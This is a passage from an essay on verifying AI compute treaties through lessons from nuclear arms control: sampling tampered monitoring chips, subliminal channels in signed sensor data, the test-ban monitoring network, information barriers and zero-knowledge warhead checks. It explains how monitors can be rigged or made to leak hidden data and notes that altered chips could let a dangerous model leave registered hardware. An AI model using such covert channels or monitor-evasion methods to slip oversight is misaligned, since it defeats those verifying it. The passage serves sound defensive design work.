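1 − (1 − p × d)ⁿ

The table keeps p at one in 1,000. Its second row uses Bochum's overall success rate, 37 out of 40.

| Chance of recognizing an altered chip (d) | 1 altered chip | 100 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 0.1% | 10% | 63% | 95% |
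| 92.5% | 0.09% | 9% | 60% | 94% |
| 50% | 0.05% | 5% | 39% | 78% |
| 10% | 0.01% | 1% | 10% | 26% |

Even this estimate is optimistic, because it treats each examination as an independent chance to find the change. Someone who alters 3,000 chips will probably make the same change to each, so if the microscope can't detect it in one chip, examining more of them won't help. If there is a 50% chance that the method can't detect the change at all, the chance of finding any of the 3,000 altered chips is about 48% instead of 78%.

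Aarne and Petrie would also save money by imaging only some of the sampled chips and giving the rest cheaper tests. If one sampled chip in ten were imaged, only one chip in 10,000 overall would be, and imaging would have about a 10% chance of catching at least one of 1,000 altered chips.

Sampling still strongly deters altering chips in bulk. If B rigged 50,000 accelerators at the factory to hide their work, the sample would almost certainly include at least one of them. Even if A recognized the change only one time in ten, it would have a better than 99% chance of detecting at least one rigged chip, as long as the misses were independent.

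A single altered chip, however, has only a probability p of being in the sample, so catching it 95% of the time would mean destroying 95% of the chips. Whether this matters depends on what the treaty is for. It would matter little for a cap on training computation, because at the speed assumed earlier for B's accelerators, one chip would need almost 8,000 years to perform 10²⁶ operations. The exception would be a system in which one device adds up the total for the whole data center, since altering that device could falsify the total.

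Other goals are much more fragile. A single altered chip could let a dangerous model leave registered hardware despite a rule against it. In the right place, such a chip could also leak the host's research. Aarne and Petrie add that a few compromised chips would allow small violations of rules on running a model or training it further. A and B need other defenses for these goals, such as physical controls on what data can leave the building.

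### Watching the factory

Aarne and Petrie therefore want to make it hard to alter chips in the first place. Under their proposal, staff from an international body or the member states would watch production in person and through cameras, perhaps with one resident observer from each major bloc always present. Some machines might require the body's authorization to make a different design. Workers would go through background checks for links to intelligence agencies, and chips would travel between sites in tamper-evident packaging.

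A separate organization would test every monitoring processor, so that a factory could not approve its own work. Each production line's chips would go at random to different laboratories, so an attacker who had corrupted a factory and one laboratory would also have to corrupt the random assignment. Sampled devices would undergo longer tests, including a check that they disable themselves when someone tampers with them.

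Customers would also receive a random selection of devices. Arms controllers have used a similar method to choose among copies of a measuring instrument. Suppose B buys a fifth of all production and needs 50,000 altered chips. It would have to get about 250,000 through the factory, and about 200,000 of those would go to other customers, any of whom might take one apart.

Random allocation protects less well against tampering with only a few chips. If B altered just ten, there would be an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) that at least one would reach B's own data centers, but only about a 1% chance that the one-in-1,000 sample would catch any of them. A would then be relying almost entirely on the observers and on the tests that every chip undergoes.

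Aarne and Petrie think that defeating all these layers would be extremely difficult, even for a small number of chips, and that a partial version would probably be enough to keep production from being the weakest link. That seems plausible if the layers are independent. A government could undermine several layers at once if the factory and the laboratories were all on its territory, so the testing sites should be in different countries. The random draws also have to be fair, and A and B can make them by combining secretly chosen numbers, as they would when the design needs an arbitrary number.

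Getting inspectors into the factory may be the hardest part. A foundry would have to let foreign officials stand beside machines whose settings it hides from its own customers, and a plant that makes advanced accelerators also makes chips for hundreds of other products. It would be easier to start with a small production line that makes only the monitoring processor and uses an older process with fewer secrets.

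## Monitoring data both sides can read: the test-ban sensors

Even a correctly made chip has to send its reports out of B's building. A can't see what B does to them on the way, and B may not know everything they contain. American engineers faced the same problem in the 1970s with a much simpler instrument, the seismometer.

### A seismometer in the other side's ground

The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater, but not underground. Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues (2026) explain in *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* that the United States and the Soviet Union had discussed banning all tests but could not agree on how many on-site inspections to allow. Satellites could watch for explosions in space and the atmosphere, and *Verification of Arms Control Treaties*, by the American weapons laboratory Sandia National Laboratories, describes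 the instruments Sandia helped design for them. Underground tests shake the ground, and small ones are easiest to detect from nearby, inside the country that may be testing.

In the late 1970s the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain held talks on banning all nuclear tests, and discussed placing sealed seismic stations on one another's territory. The Soviet Union had long been suspicious of such ideas. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, the Soviet position was that verification without disarmament amounted to espionage. Soviet officials were unlikely to welcome an American station that sent home messages they couldn't read.

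Gustavus Simmons, who led Sandia's work on cryptography, spent years on this problem. Protecting the sensors was fairly easy. According to *Nuclear Command and Control*, another chapter of Anderson's security textbook, the seismometers sat in a steel tube in a drill hole filled with concrete, so they would probably detect anyone digging toward them. The data was more vulnerable once it left the hole, because the host could replace the record of an explosion with one that showed no explosion.

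Encrypting the data along with some agreed content for the inspector to look for would have prevented this, because the host couldn't have produced a convincing message without the key. But the host also couldn't have known whether the messages contained ground movements or, say, intercepted radio traffic.

### Authentication without secrecy

Simmons's solution let the host read every message but not forge one. In the modern form, the sensor sends its reading unencrypted, along with a tag, a number it calculates from the reading and a secret key. If anyone changes the reading, the tag no longer matches it.

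Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, gives an example that shows how much protection this offers. The sensor takes a reading of 48 binary digits, adds 16 zeros, and encrypts all 64 digits together. The inspector decrypts the message and accepts it only if it ends in 16 zeros. A forger without the key can only guess, and the chance of success is

2⁴⁸ ÷ 2⁶⁴ = 1 in 65,536

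Each additional zero halves that chance. In this older form, the host gets a key to decrypt the message, which serves the same purpose as sending the reading unencrypted. When the host checks the message depends on the kind of key.

With a shared secret key, anyone who can check a tag can also make one. A therefore can't give B the key until a message has gone out, and the sensor has to use a new key for the next message. B then confirms that the tag was correct and that no other data was sent in its place, but by that time any leak has already happened. Simmons warns that the risk may be unacceptable if the message is very long. The arrangement is even less useful to state C. By the time C examines the record, A and B both have the key, so either could have forged the record.

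Public-key signatures largely solve both problems. The sensor signs its readings, as an attesting chip does. A, B and C can all hold the public key, because that key can check signatures but not make them.

| Who checks | Shared secret key | Public-key signature |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inspector | Can confirm that the reading is genuine | Can confirm that the reading is genuine |
| Host | Can check the tag only after the message has gone | Can check the signature before forwarding the message |
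| Third state | Cannot tell who made the tag | Can check the signature, if nobody has the private key outside the sensor |

The condition in the last cell is hard to meet. If A made the private key, A could fabricate a violation. Either side could also disown an embarrassing record by announcing that an official with access to the key had defected. *Nuclear Command and Control* explains that the seismic package therefore had to generate its keys internally, after both sides had sealed it.

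B also had to worry about hidden functions in equipment that A had built. One proposed remedy was "cut and choose", in which A supplies several identical devices and B dismantles some of them before installing another. If A rigs one of ten devices, and B installs one at random and dismantles the other nine, A has a 90% chance of getting caught, provided that B's engineers can recognize a rigged device.

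In his 1988 paper *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, Simmons went further and linked two or more authentication channels in a chain. Roughly, each state contributes its own channel and has to trust only that one. An undetectable forgery would require all the states to collude. If one state published its own key to cast doubt on a record, the other states' authentication would still stand. After almost two decades of work, Simmons considered this a complete technical solution, but he assumed that the sensor itself was sound and dealt only with manipulation of the data.

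### Ten hidden digits and a thousand silos

Simmons had also found a way to cheat. In 1983 he illustrated it with two prisoners who want to plan an escape. The warden lets them exchange messages but reads them all, so they have to hide the plan in messages that look innocent. In the treaty case, the prisoners are the sensor and the inspector that built it, and the warden is the host.

The simplest version hides one bit. Suppose the sensor secretly has two signing keys, and B's public key accepts signatures from both. The sensor signs with one key to send a hidden 0 and with the other to send a hidden 1. Either way, B finds an accurate reading with a valid signature, so B cannot detect the hidden bit by examining the message. Simmons called this a subliminal channel.

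Many signature methods offer far more than two choices because the signer picks a new random number each time, as A and B do when they sign a chip's certificate. A rigged sensor can try random numbers until the signature happens to end in the binary digits it wants to send. Each hidden digit doubles the work, so hiding ten takes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, attempts on average. A modern processor could do that in moments. Simmons showed that if the inspector knows the signing key, a common type of signature could carry as much hidden information as the open message did, which is another reason to generate the key inside the sealed package.

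*The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) traces the discovery of these channels to a plan the United States was considering in 1978 to let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. In Anderson's version, giant trucks would have shuffled 100 missiles among the silos. A Soviet sensor in each silo would have reported a single digit showing whether a missile was there, with a signature that the Americans couldn't forge. A Soviet first strike would then have had to destroy all 1,000 silos.

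Ten binary digits have 1,024 combinations, enough to give every silo its own number. If a sensor could detect its location and hide ten digits in its signature, the Soviet Union would have needed to attack only 100 silos. Alternatively, the sensor could have hidden one digit in each of ten reports, which would take only two signing attempts per report on average.

Some of the historical details are doubtful. In a 2018 ScienceBlogs article, Klaus Schmeh, who writes about codes, linked the plan to SALT II, the 1979 arms agreement, and could not work out from Simmons's account how the original attack worked. One of his readers doubted that SALT II had limited Minuteman missiles in this way and thought Simmons might have meant the newer MX missile. The summary of SALT II by Mayhew and colleagues supports the doubt, since it mentions no limit of 100 missiles and no sensors in silos. The MX plan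 that President Carter announced in 1979 involved 200 missiles and 4,600 shelters, so a hidden address would have needed 13 digits instead of ten.

This uncertainty affects the story more than the mathematics, which other cryptographers have confirmed. But it is unclear how close the flaw came to causing harm. Schmeh says the National Security Agency thought the attack would be easy to prevent in practice, and that the United States dropped the plan because of its cost.

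### Removing the choice

The obvious remedy is a signature method that allows only one valid signature for each reading. *Nuclear Command and Control* recommends RSA, an older type of signature that needs no random number. RSA meets this requirement if A and B also fix how the sensor prepares each reading for signing. B can then use the public key to confirm that the sensor sent the valid signature.

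A fixed rule inside the sensor for choosing the "random" number is not enough. Many modern programs calculate the number from the message and the private key, so an honest device always produces the same signature for the same message. But a rigged sensor could ignore the rule and still produce valid signatures, and B would need the private key to check whether the sensor had followed it.

A and B can instead create the randomness together. *Subliminal-Free Authentication and Signature* (Desmedt, 1988) describes a scheme in which the host, B, reads the sensor's messages and also mixes its own random numbers into the exchange. This destroys anything the sensor has hidden in its random choices, but A can still confirm that the message came from the sensor. The joint signature for chip certificates works on a similar principle.

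Desmedt acknowledges that some covert channels remain. The sensor can convey one digit by stopping partway through the exchange, though B will notice the interruption. It can also vary the exact timing or electrical form of its signal. B can counter much of this by storing each message and retransmitting it on a fixed schedule with its own equipment.

A sensor's maker who chooses the public key could also hide a short message in it. That matters little if the key never changes, but each replacement key could carry another message. Even the published numbers a signature method uses can create a hidden channel. *The Newton Channel*, by Anderson, Vaudenay and colleagues, examines a prime number from the original specification of DSA, an American signature standard. In an older method called ElGamal, the same prime would have allowed about 352 hidden digits in every signature, though DSA itself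 avoided the problem. As with Dual_EC_DRBG, the designers of a treaty device would have to explain where such numbers came from.

A perfect signature also wouldn't stop a rigged sensor from hiding a message in its readings. The last digits of a seismic measurement are mostly noise, so B would have trouble telling whether the sensor had replaced some of them. Anderson's *Stretching the Limits of Steganography* describes the same trick with digital pictures. The seismic stations would have produced about 10⁸ bits a day, so using one in a thousand for the message would hide 100,000 bits a day, enough for 10,000 silo addresses.

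B can't add noise to a signed reading to damage a hidden message, as a censor can with a picture, because any change invalidates the signature. Instead, A and B would have to agree on how precise the readings need to be, and a component that both have examined would have to round them to that precision before signing.

In *Results concerning the bandwidth of subliminal channels*, Simmons (1998) asked whether a "subliminal-free" channel is a contradiction in terms. If it is, the practical aim is to keep the leak smaller than the secrets the host needs to protect, which is much easier when those secrets are large.

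### The network that grew out of this work

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in September 1996. Its International Monitoring System is the largest example of treaty monitoring with data that every side can read. The full system will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories around the world. The stations detect vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans, very low-frequency sound in the air, and radioactive particles and gases. By 2025 the treaty's preparatory organization in Vienna had certified just over 300 of the 337 facilities.

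The treaty has never entered into force because 44 named states must all ratify it first. By 2025, 187 states had signed it and 178 had ratified it. Among the 44, China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed without ratifying, Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, and India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed. The network operates under provisional arrangements, but nobody can demand an on-site inspection until the treaty is in force.

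With so many members, shared secret keys would be impractical. A separate secret key for each of 187 states at each of 321 stations would mean about 60,000 keys. If all the states shared one key for each station, any of them could forge its data. With public-key signatures, one key pair per station is enough. In the Sandia report *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, Draelos recommended public-key authentication partly for this reason, and wanted it at every critical station.

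Draelos's *Initial CTBT international monitoring system security findings and recommendations* calls for signing the commands sent to stations as well as the readings, protecting the sensors against tampering, and storing data at the station for a short time. A forged command that turned down a sensor's sensitivity before a test could be as damaging as a forged reading. *Data Authentication Demonstration for Radionuclide Stations* (1999) describes a trial in which Sandia signed a station's data, checked it at a data center, authenticated commands, and replaced the station's keys remotely.

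The stations send their data to the International Data Centre in Vienna, which the same 1996 security findings identified as a potential single point of failure. Equal access reduces this risk, because every member state is entitled to the raw data as well as the center's analysis, and can run its own. If someone in Vienna altered a reading, a state that checked the station's signature would notice. The treaty leaves it to the states to judge whether an event was a nuclear test.

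Signing the data can't force the host state to send it. In August 2019, an explosion during a Russian weapons test at Nyonoksa, on the White Sea, killed several people and released radiation. Within days, four Russian stations that monitor radioactivity stopped transmitting. Russian officials said that sharing the data was voluntary. Two of the stations soon resumed and began sending the missing data, but why the stations stopped remains disputed. Other states could see that the readings had stopped, which is useful evidence, but they couldn't use cryptography to find out what the stations had measured.

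The network detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests without the country's cooperation or any stations on its territory, because seismic waves cross borders. A state gains little by rigging its own seismometer if its neighbors' instruments record the same explosion. A training run in B's data center sends no comparable signal to other countries, so A would depend much more heavily on the instruments inside the center.

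### Which AI measurements can travel in the clear

Sandia could not have expected the Soviet Union to host a seismic system whose design was secret, because the host has to know the message format, how the sensor signs messages, and how to check the signatures. According to *Nuclear Command and Control*, results on authentication codes and subliminal channels began to appear at scientific conferences in the early 1980s, and the benefits of public design review turned out to outweigh the help it gave opponents. But even in the silo plan, where each message was a single readable digit for missile or no missile, the signature could still have revealed the silo's address.

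Some AI measurements resemble seismic readings. B could let A see the number of installed chips, their serial numbers, the data center's daily electricity use, and the total number of operations over a month. According to Simmons, the host checks a message by confirming that it is exactly what the host expected. These measurements suit that check better than seismic readings do, because B can't predict the noise in a seismometer but can keep its own count of chips and operations and refuse to forward a report that doesn't match.

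The level of detail matters as much as the type of measurement. Daily electricity use reveals little, but measuring one chip's power thousands of times a second might reveal how B's model works. An hourly count of operations could show A when B starts an important project. A and B would therefore have to negotiate how often each meter reports and to how many digits.

Hidden digits threaten B's keys more than its models. Suppose a rigged monitoring chip reports once a minute and hides ten binary digits in each signature, or 14,400 a day. A model with a trillion parameters, at eight digits each, contains 8 trillion digits and would take about 1.5 million years to leak. An encryption key of 256 digits would leak in 26 minutes, and if A had already stolen an encrypted copy of the model, A could then read it. The chip that signs reports should therefore have no access to B's other keys.

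To confirm what B was training, A might also want to examine the model's parameters, the training data, the program code or the traffic between chips. Signing this data would prove it was genuine, but sending it unencrypted would reveal B's research to A. Checking it requires equipment that can examine the data and release only an agreed result.

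## Measuring secret weapons with equipment both sides accept

Since the late 1980s, physicists have been trying to build equipment that both sides would accept for measuring nuclear warheads. An inspector can confirm that a closed container holds a warhead by measuring the radiation it emits. But the inspector could also use the same measurement to learn how to build a warhead.

### Why the measurement gives away the design

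Plutonium and highly enriched uranium emit gamma rays and neutrons, which a detector can count from a few meters away. Each isotope emits gamma rays at particular energies, so a spectrum, a count of the rays at each energy, identifies the material. The spectrum also depends on how much material there is, its shape and what surrounds it. Mayhew and colleagues point out that the surrounding parts distort the radiation in a way that can expose the warhead's internal structure, and that this distortion also makes it easier for a dishonest host to pass off some other radioactive object as a warhead.

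Nuclear states have legal as well as military reasons to protect this information. NORSAR (2012), a Norwegian research institute, notes that giving inspectors unrestricted access to warheads would breach both sides' obligations under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which is meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

For decades, arms control treaties avoided the problem by counting missiles, submarines and bombers. Warheads in storage mattered less because nobody could use them in a surprise attack, but they matter more as arsenals shrink. A state with 4,000 warheads gains little by hiding a few, but one or two hidden warheads could be decisive if every other country had disarmed.

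### From the detector to a yes or no

An information barrier is equipment that measures something secret but releases only an agreed result, such as pass or fail. The host needs certification that nothing else gets out, and the inspector needs authentication that the result is genuine.

American, Russian and international experts jointly specified one such system, the AVNG. Langner, Hsue and colleagues (2001), in *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium*, describe it roughly as follows:

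1. The host puts the closed container in a shielded enclosure with a neutron counter and a gamma-ray detector made of very pure germanium.
2. Electronics sort the gamma rays by energy and record how many neutrons arrive close together.
3. Simple computers calculate the agreed properties from these data.
4. Another component compares each property with its threshold and reduces the figures to yes or no.
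5. A one-way link carries those answers to indicators outside the barrier.

The AVNG was meant to check whether a container held plutonium, whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 was below 0.1, as it is in weapon-grade material, and whether there was more plutonium than an agreed minimum.

The third answer needs both detectors. The neutrons come mainly from plutonium-240, and the gamma rays give the ratio of the two isotopes. Suppose the neutron data indicate 60 grams of plutonium-240 and the ratio is 0.06 (both figures are invented). Then

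mass of plutonium-239 = 60 ÷ 0.06 = 1,000 grams

If the minimum is 500 grams, the inspector learns only that the object meets it. But the equipment has to hold the secret figures briefly, so the specification required memory that loses its contents without power. The computers had no hard drives, and their programs were stored on chips that nobody could rewrite.

The AVNG also had an open mode, in which inspectors could measure unclassified material and see all the data. In secure mode they saw only the yes-or-no result. If anyone opened the equipment in secure mode, a separate circuit called the "security watchdog" cut the power, which erased the measurements.

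The watchdog had no data connection to the measuring equipment, so the equipment received no signal showing which mode it was in. This gives the inspector some assurance that the equipment behaves the same way in both modes, although a rigged analyzer might still identify a particular object from its radiation.

### Attributes and templates

The AVNG is an attribute system, which checks whether an object's properties fall within agreed ranges. Narrowing a range excludes more fakes but reveals more about the weapon's design. The United States had already disclosed that all its plutonium pits (the cores of its weapons) contain at least 500 grams of plutonium. Passing a 500-gram test therefore reveals nothing new about an American pit's mass, but the test can't distinguish the pit from any other piece of weapon-grade plutonium of at least that mass.

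Calibration is another difficulty. Inspectors would normally test an instrument on an independently checked sample similar to the objects they will measure, but here such samples are classified. Langner and colleagues therefore wanted methods that inspectors could calibrate with unclassified material, even if it was quite unlike the weapons.

A template system compares each object with a recorded measurement of a trusted reference and reports only whether they match. *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) explains that this method can use cheaper, less precise detectors and take minutes instead of hours. The best-known example is the Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS), which Sandia built.

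A template system requires someone to store the template, which is itself secret, between inspections. A match also shows only that two objects are alike, so if the reference is a fake, identical fakes will pass. Inspectors could get a more reliable reference by picking a warhead at random from a deployed missile, since a state is unlikely to deploy dummies just to fool them.

### The Trilateral Initiative and the Los Alamos demonstration

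The AVNG specification came out of the Trilateral Initiative, which ran from 1996 to 2002. Shea's *The Trilateral Initiative* describes it as an effort to let Russia and the United States place plutonium and uranium from weapons under permanent monitoring by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) while the material was still in classified forms.

American laboratories built a first prototype and demonstrated it in June 1999 at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico. They used a variety of computers, partly to provoke discussion. The experts wrote the joint specification afterwards.

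A second American prototype measured a pit, part of a real weapon, in front of Russian officials. *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration (FMTTD)* gives the date as August 16, 2000, and the place as Los Alamos. The system checked six attributes: the presence of plutonium, its isotopic ratio, its mass, its age, its symmetry, and the absence of plutonium oxide. The demonstration was not formally part of the Trilateral Initiative, although it involved many of the same experts.

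The Americans first measured two unclassified plutonium samples in open mode, so that the Russians could follow the data. They then switched to secure mode and measured the pit. Still in secure mode, they remeasured one of the unclassified samples, chosen by the Russians, to show that the answers were consistent. Finally, the Americans showed that the system shut down if someone tried to breach the barrier, and invited the Russians to look at the equipment up close.

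This is good evidence that the United States, as host, could accept an information barrier. The country let foreign officials watch a measurement of a genuine pit, and the system released only the agreed answers. The evidence for authentication is much weaker, because the Americans had built the equipment and supplied the samples, and the Russians could not bring the computers home and take them apart.

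The prototypes also had intermittent faults that appeared in secure mode but not in open mode. Engineers spent a lot of time looking for the causes because secure mode gave no diagnostic information. Langner and colleagues suggested a private display that would show error codes only to the host. The display would need its own one-way barrier to assure the inspector that the host wasn't using it to tamper with the system.

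The initiative never reached routine inspections. Shea blames new administrations in both countries, which decided "to end the effort, call it a success, and walk away". Mayhew and colleagues also mention unresolved questions about how to authenticate the equipment and what would count as irreversible. The parties had worked out possible approaches only for plutonium, not for highly enriched uranium.

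### A Russian barrier and a British-Norwegian one

Work on the AVNG continued after the initiative ended. The United States paid for the system, but the Russian nuclear weapons institute VNIIEF built it and demonstrated it in Russia in 2009. It checked the three agreed attributes, and the team tested it on reference materials made in Russia.

According to Smith and MacArthur (2019), AVNG relied more on software to control access to information than earlier American systems had. Its detectors were in what was essentially a shielded room instead of shielded boxes. The Russians could presumably certify a system they had built themselves. American inspectors would have faced the same difficulty the Russians had faced at Los Alamos, and the greater reliance on software probably made it worse, since a program is harder to inspect than a switch.

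In 2007 the United Kingdom and Norway began developing a barrier together. This was the first such project to include a state, Norway, that has no nuclear weapons and is barred from learning how they work. In one of their joint exercises, in 2009, Norway played a nuclear state called Torland, and the British played inspectors from another fictional state, Luvania, who monitored the dismantlement of a mock weapon.

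The joint barrier had two versions. The first detected cobalt-60, a radioactive isotope used as a safe stand-in for weapon material. The second was designed to measure the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240. The British and Norwegian engineers published the software and circuit diagrams, so the device was close to an open design. But its processor was a commercial chip from Atmel, an American company, and a circuit diagram doesn't show what is inside the chips.

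The processors in these systems varied a great deal, as some examples from Kütt and Glaser's survey show:

| System | Builder | Method | Processor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Los Alamos demonstration, 2000 | American laboratories | Attributes | Intel 386 and 486 |
| TRIS | Sandia | Template | 586-class |
| UK-Norway barrier | Joint team | Attributes | Atmel ATmega 2560 |
| IBX, 2015 | Kütt and Glaser's team | Template | ARM processor on a Xilinx chip |

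Britain and Norway agreed on a processor, but they are allies and used it only for research. There is no public evidence that the United States and Russia ever both accepted one for inspecting warheads.

Mayhew and colleagues confirmed in April 2026 that no treaty had yet used any of these systems. Kütt and Glaser think that distrust of the electronics is the main obstacle and that no system has yet satisfied both the host and the inspector.

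### Tape measures and neutron detectors

The treaties that did work used much simpler equipment. The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), signed in 1991, limited missiles, bombers and the warheads it attributed to them. Each inspection team could bring five 30-meter tape measures, ten plumb bobs, two cameras and one flashlight per inspector. At the gates of missile factories, inspectors had video cameras, along with infrared beams and road sensors that detected vehicles.

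A tape measure is easy to trust because the host can check it against one of its own. Inspectors could use one to check whether a missile stage or its container was shorter than the smallest item the treaty limited. If it was, they often had no reason to look inside.

START and its successor, New START, allowed one kind of radiation measurement. Inspectors could use a neutron detector to confirm that an object was non-nuclear, as the host had declared. An honest host had little to hide, because the detector should register only the natural background. Under New START, the host covered the objects on the front of a missile, and inspectors could count them and test any that the host said were not nuclear warheads. Inspectors did not have to prove that the remaining objects were warheads.

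New START entered into force on February 5, 2011, according to Woolf (2011), in *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*. It capped each side's deployed strategic warheads at 1,550. It was due to last ten years, and in 2021 the parties extended it for another five, the longest extension the treaty allowed. It expired on February 5, 2026, and nothing has replaced it.

By then, there had been no inspections for almost six years. The two countries had carried out 328 before suspending them in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022 Russia said it was temporarily exempting its sites from inspection, and in February 2023 it suspended its participation in the treaty, although it promised to respect the numerical limits. Both countries had used the inspection equipment for years, so it wasn't the obstacle.

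### Who was last alone with the equipment?

Even if both parties approve a design, they must still agree on who keeps the working unit. If the host has it overnight before an inspection, the inspector may suspect that the host has tampered with it to change the result. If the inspector brings it, the host may suspect that it contains a hidden recorder. Each party therefore wants to be the last to examine the unit in private.

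MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, propose making several copies of the measurement system. In outline, the host checks the copies, and then one is selected for the inspection. The inspector takes some of the others home to examine thoroughly, and the parties put the rest under joint seal as spares. Both parties test the selected copy together before using it.

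The inspector is never alone with the selected copy, so it cannot add a recorder. The host has access to the copies, but before it knows which one the inspector will choose. This is like the "cut and choose" approach for seismic sensors, with the roles reversed. The inspector has to dissect the other copies, because the host may refuse to release the one used in a measurement, in case it still contains secrets.

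Suppose the host supplies 10 units and has secretly altered d of them. The inspector picks one at random for the inspection and takes four others home. If the examination always finds an alteration, the host succeeds only if the chosen unit is altered and all four of the others are sound. The probability is

(d ÷ 10) × C(10 − d, 4) ÷ C(9, 4)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With two altered units, this is 0.2 × 70 ÷ 126, or about 11%.

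| Altered units | Cheating succeeds | Inspector finds an altered unit | Neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| 2 | 11% | 67% | 22% |
| 3 | 8% | 83% | 8% |
| 4 | 5% | 93% | 2% |
| 6 | 0.5% | 99.5% | 0% |

Altering two units is the host's best choice, and even then it is six times as likely to be caught as to succeed. Those odds would probably deter a host that would lose a great deal from exposure, but they might not deter one that needed to hide a single weapon and was already willing to leave the treaty. In the last column, the altered units are all among the sealed spares, so the parties should repeat the selection before putting a spare into service.

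The host's chance of success depends heavily on the inspector's skill. If each examination has only a 50% chance of finding an alteration, the host's best choice is to alter four units, and its chance of success rises to about 18%. If the inspector's methods can't detect that kind of alteration, the host can alter all 10 and always succeed.

Researchers are still working on better tests. In *Differential Fuzz Testing to Detect Tampering in Sensor Systems*, Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues (2025) adapt fuzz testing, a software security method in which a tester feeds a program many unusual inputs and watches for odd behavior. They apply it to a physical instrument, where it can test several components at once, and tried it on a common type of gamma-ray detector. Such a test could be useful because the parties can run it together without taking the unit apart.

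### An information barrier on an Apple IIe

Kütt and Glaser instead used electronics too old to have been rigged for weapons inspections. Their IBX II runs on an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its MOS 6502 processor dates from the 1970s and has only 4,237 transistors.

They argue that the 6502 processor is so limited that hiding an elaborate cheating program on it would be extremely hard. They also consider it implausible that someone rigged a chip more than forty years ago to defeat an inspection system that nobody had yet designed. Enthusiasts have photographed the chip and worked out its complete circuit, and some have built a working copy from individual transistors. The smallest details on the 6502 are hundreds of times larger than those on the newest chips the Bochum researchers imaged, so comparing a sample with the known circuit should be much easier.

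IBX II is a template system. Its detector is a sodium iodide crystal that flashes when a gamma ray hits it. Two custom circuit cards power the detector and turn the flashes into numbers. The Apple sorts 262,144 flashes by energy, which takes two to three minutes at a typical rate of 2,000 a second. It calibrates itself using a known energy from slightly radioactive welding rods around the crystal, then merges the results into 12 broad energy bands.

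To compare an object with the template, the computer calculates

χ² = sum over the 12 bands of (M − T)² ÷ T

where M is the count in a band for the object and T is the count for the template. Suppose a band in the template has 10,000 counts. A measurement of 10,100 adds 1 to the total, which is about what chance alone would produce. A measurement of 11,000 adds 100. Kütt and Glaser set 100 as the limit for a pass, but only as an example. A real limit would have to allow for differences in manufacture and age between warheads of the same type.

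They tested the system with a cobalt-60 source as the genuine object and the same source with some weak caesium-137 added as the fake. They measured each 150 times, and the scores for the two were clearly separate. The spectra were essentially as good as those from a modern instrument. The whole program took up about 4,000 bytes, roughly the length of two typed pages, so a reviewer could realistically check every instruction.

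This shows that a 1970s processor is powerful enough for the calculation. Kütt and Glaser used no plutonium or uranium, so they have not shown that the system can tell a real warhead from a good imitation. The custom cards also include two newer parts that a suspicious inspector would want to check: a ready-made power supply and a chip that converts signals to numbers. Kütt and Glaser say that simple components could replace the power supply.

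The argument from age also requires the chip to be as old as it looks. Manufacturers still make the 6502, and a host could try to put a modern chip in an old-looking package. Kütt and Glaser plan to look for ways to confirm a chip's age or to compare its circuit with the original by X-ray. They are also considering storing the program and the template on punched cards, so that inspectors could see how the data are stored. But the template would still be secret, so inspectors could not be allowed to read its card.

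### Comparing warheads without recording their secrets

In *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston object that information barriers make inspection systems more complex and harder to certify and authenticate. They looked for a measurement whose result would not need to be hidden. Their model was the zero-knowledge proof from cryptography, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else, and they wanted to do the same with a physical object.

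In their scheme, the host shines a beam of neutrons through a warhead onto a row of detectors. Each detector is a tube of gel containing tiny droplets, some of which turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them. The number of bubbles in each tube would normally reveal how much material was in the way. So before the inspection, the host secretly preloads each tube with enough bubbles to cancel out the pattern:

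final count = preload + bubbles from the inspected object

preload = N − bubbles from the reference warhead

Both parties agree on a number, N. If the inspected object matches the reference, every tube ends up with about N bubbles, and the inspector sees a flat pattern. Suppose N is 1,000 and the reference warhead lets through enough neutrons to make 600 bubbles in one tube. The host preloads that tube with 400 bubbles. A matching object brings the total to about 1,000, but one that contains less material might bring it to 1,150.

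The random variation in the total must not reveal the secret either. The total varies by about 32 from one measurement to the next, which is the square root of 1,000. If the host could insert exactly 400 bubbles each time, only the other 600 would vary, and the spread would be about 24. An inspector who repeated the measurement many times could calculate the 600 from that spread. The host therefore makes the preload with neutrons as well, so the preload varies randomly too and the spread depends only on N.

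A dishonest host could preload the detectors so that a fake produced a flat pattern. To prevent this, the host presents several preloaded sets of detectors, and the inspector decides at random which one to use with each object. With one genuine reference and one fake, the host has an even chance of guessing the pairing. Glaser (2015) puts the inspector's confidence at 50% after one round and 95% after five. If the pairing is wrong, the pattern isn't flat, and the host may expose part of the secret it was protecting.

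*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) tested the idea only by calculation. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) tested it with real neutrons. A pattern of two-inch steel and aluminum cubes, hidden under an aluminum hood, served as the warhead. The experiment used seven detectors and combined ten exposures of each object to reach an N of 1,191 bubbles.

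They measured how far each result was from a flat pattern. With seven detectors, chance alone should give a score of about 7.

| Object under the hood | Score | Probability of a score this high if the object matches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same as the reference | 6.6 | 47% |
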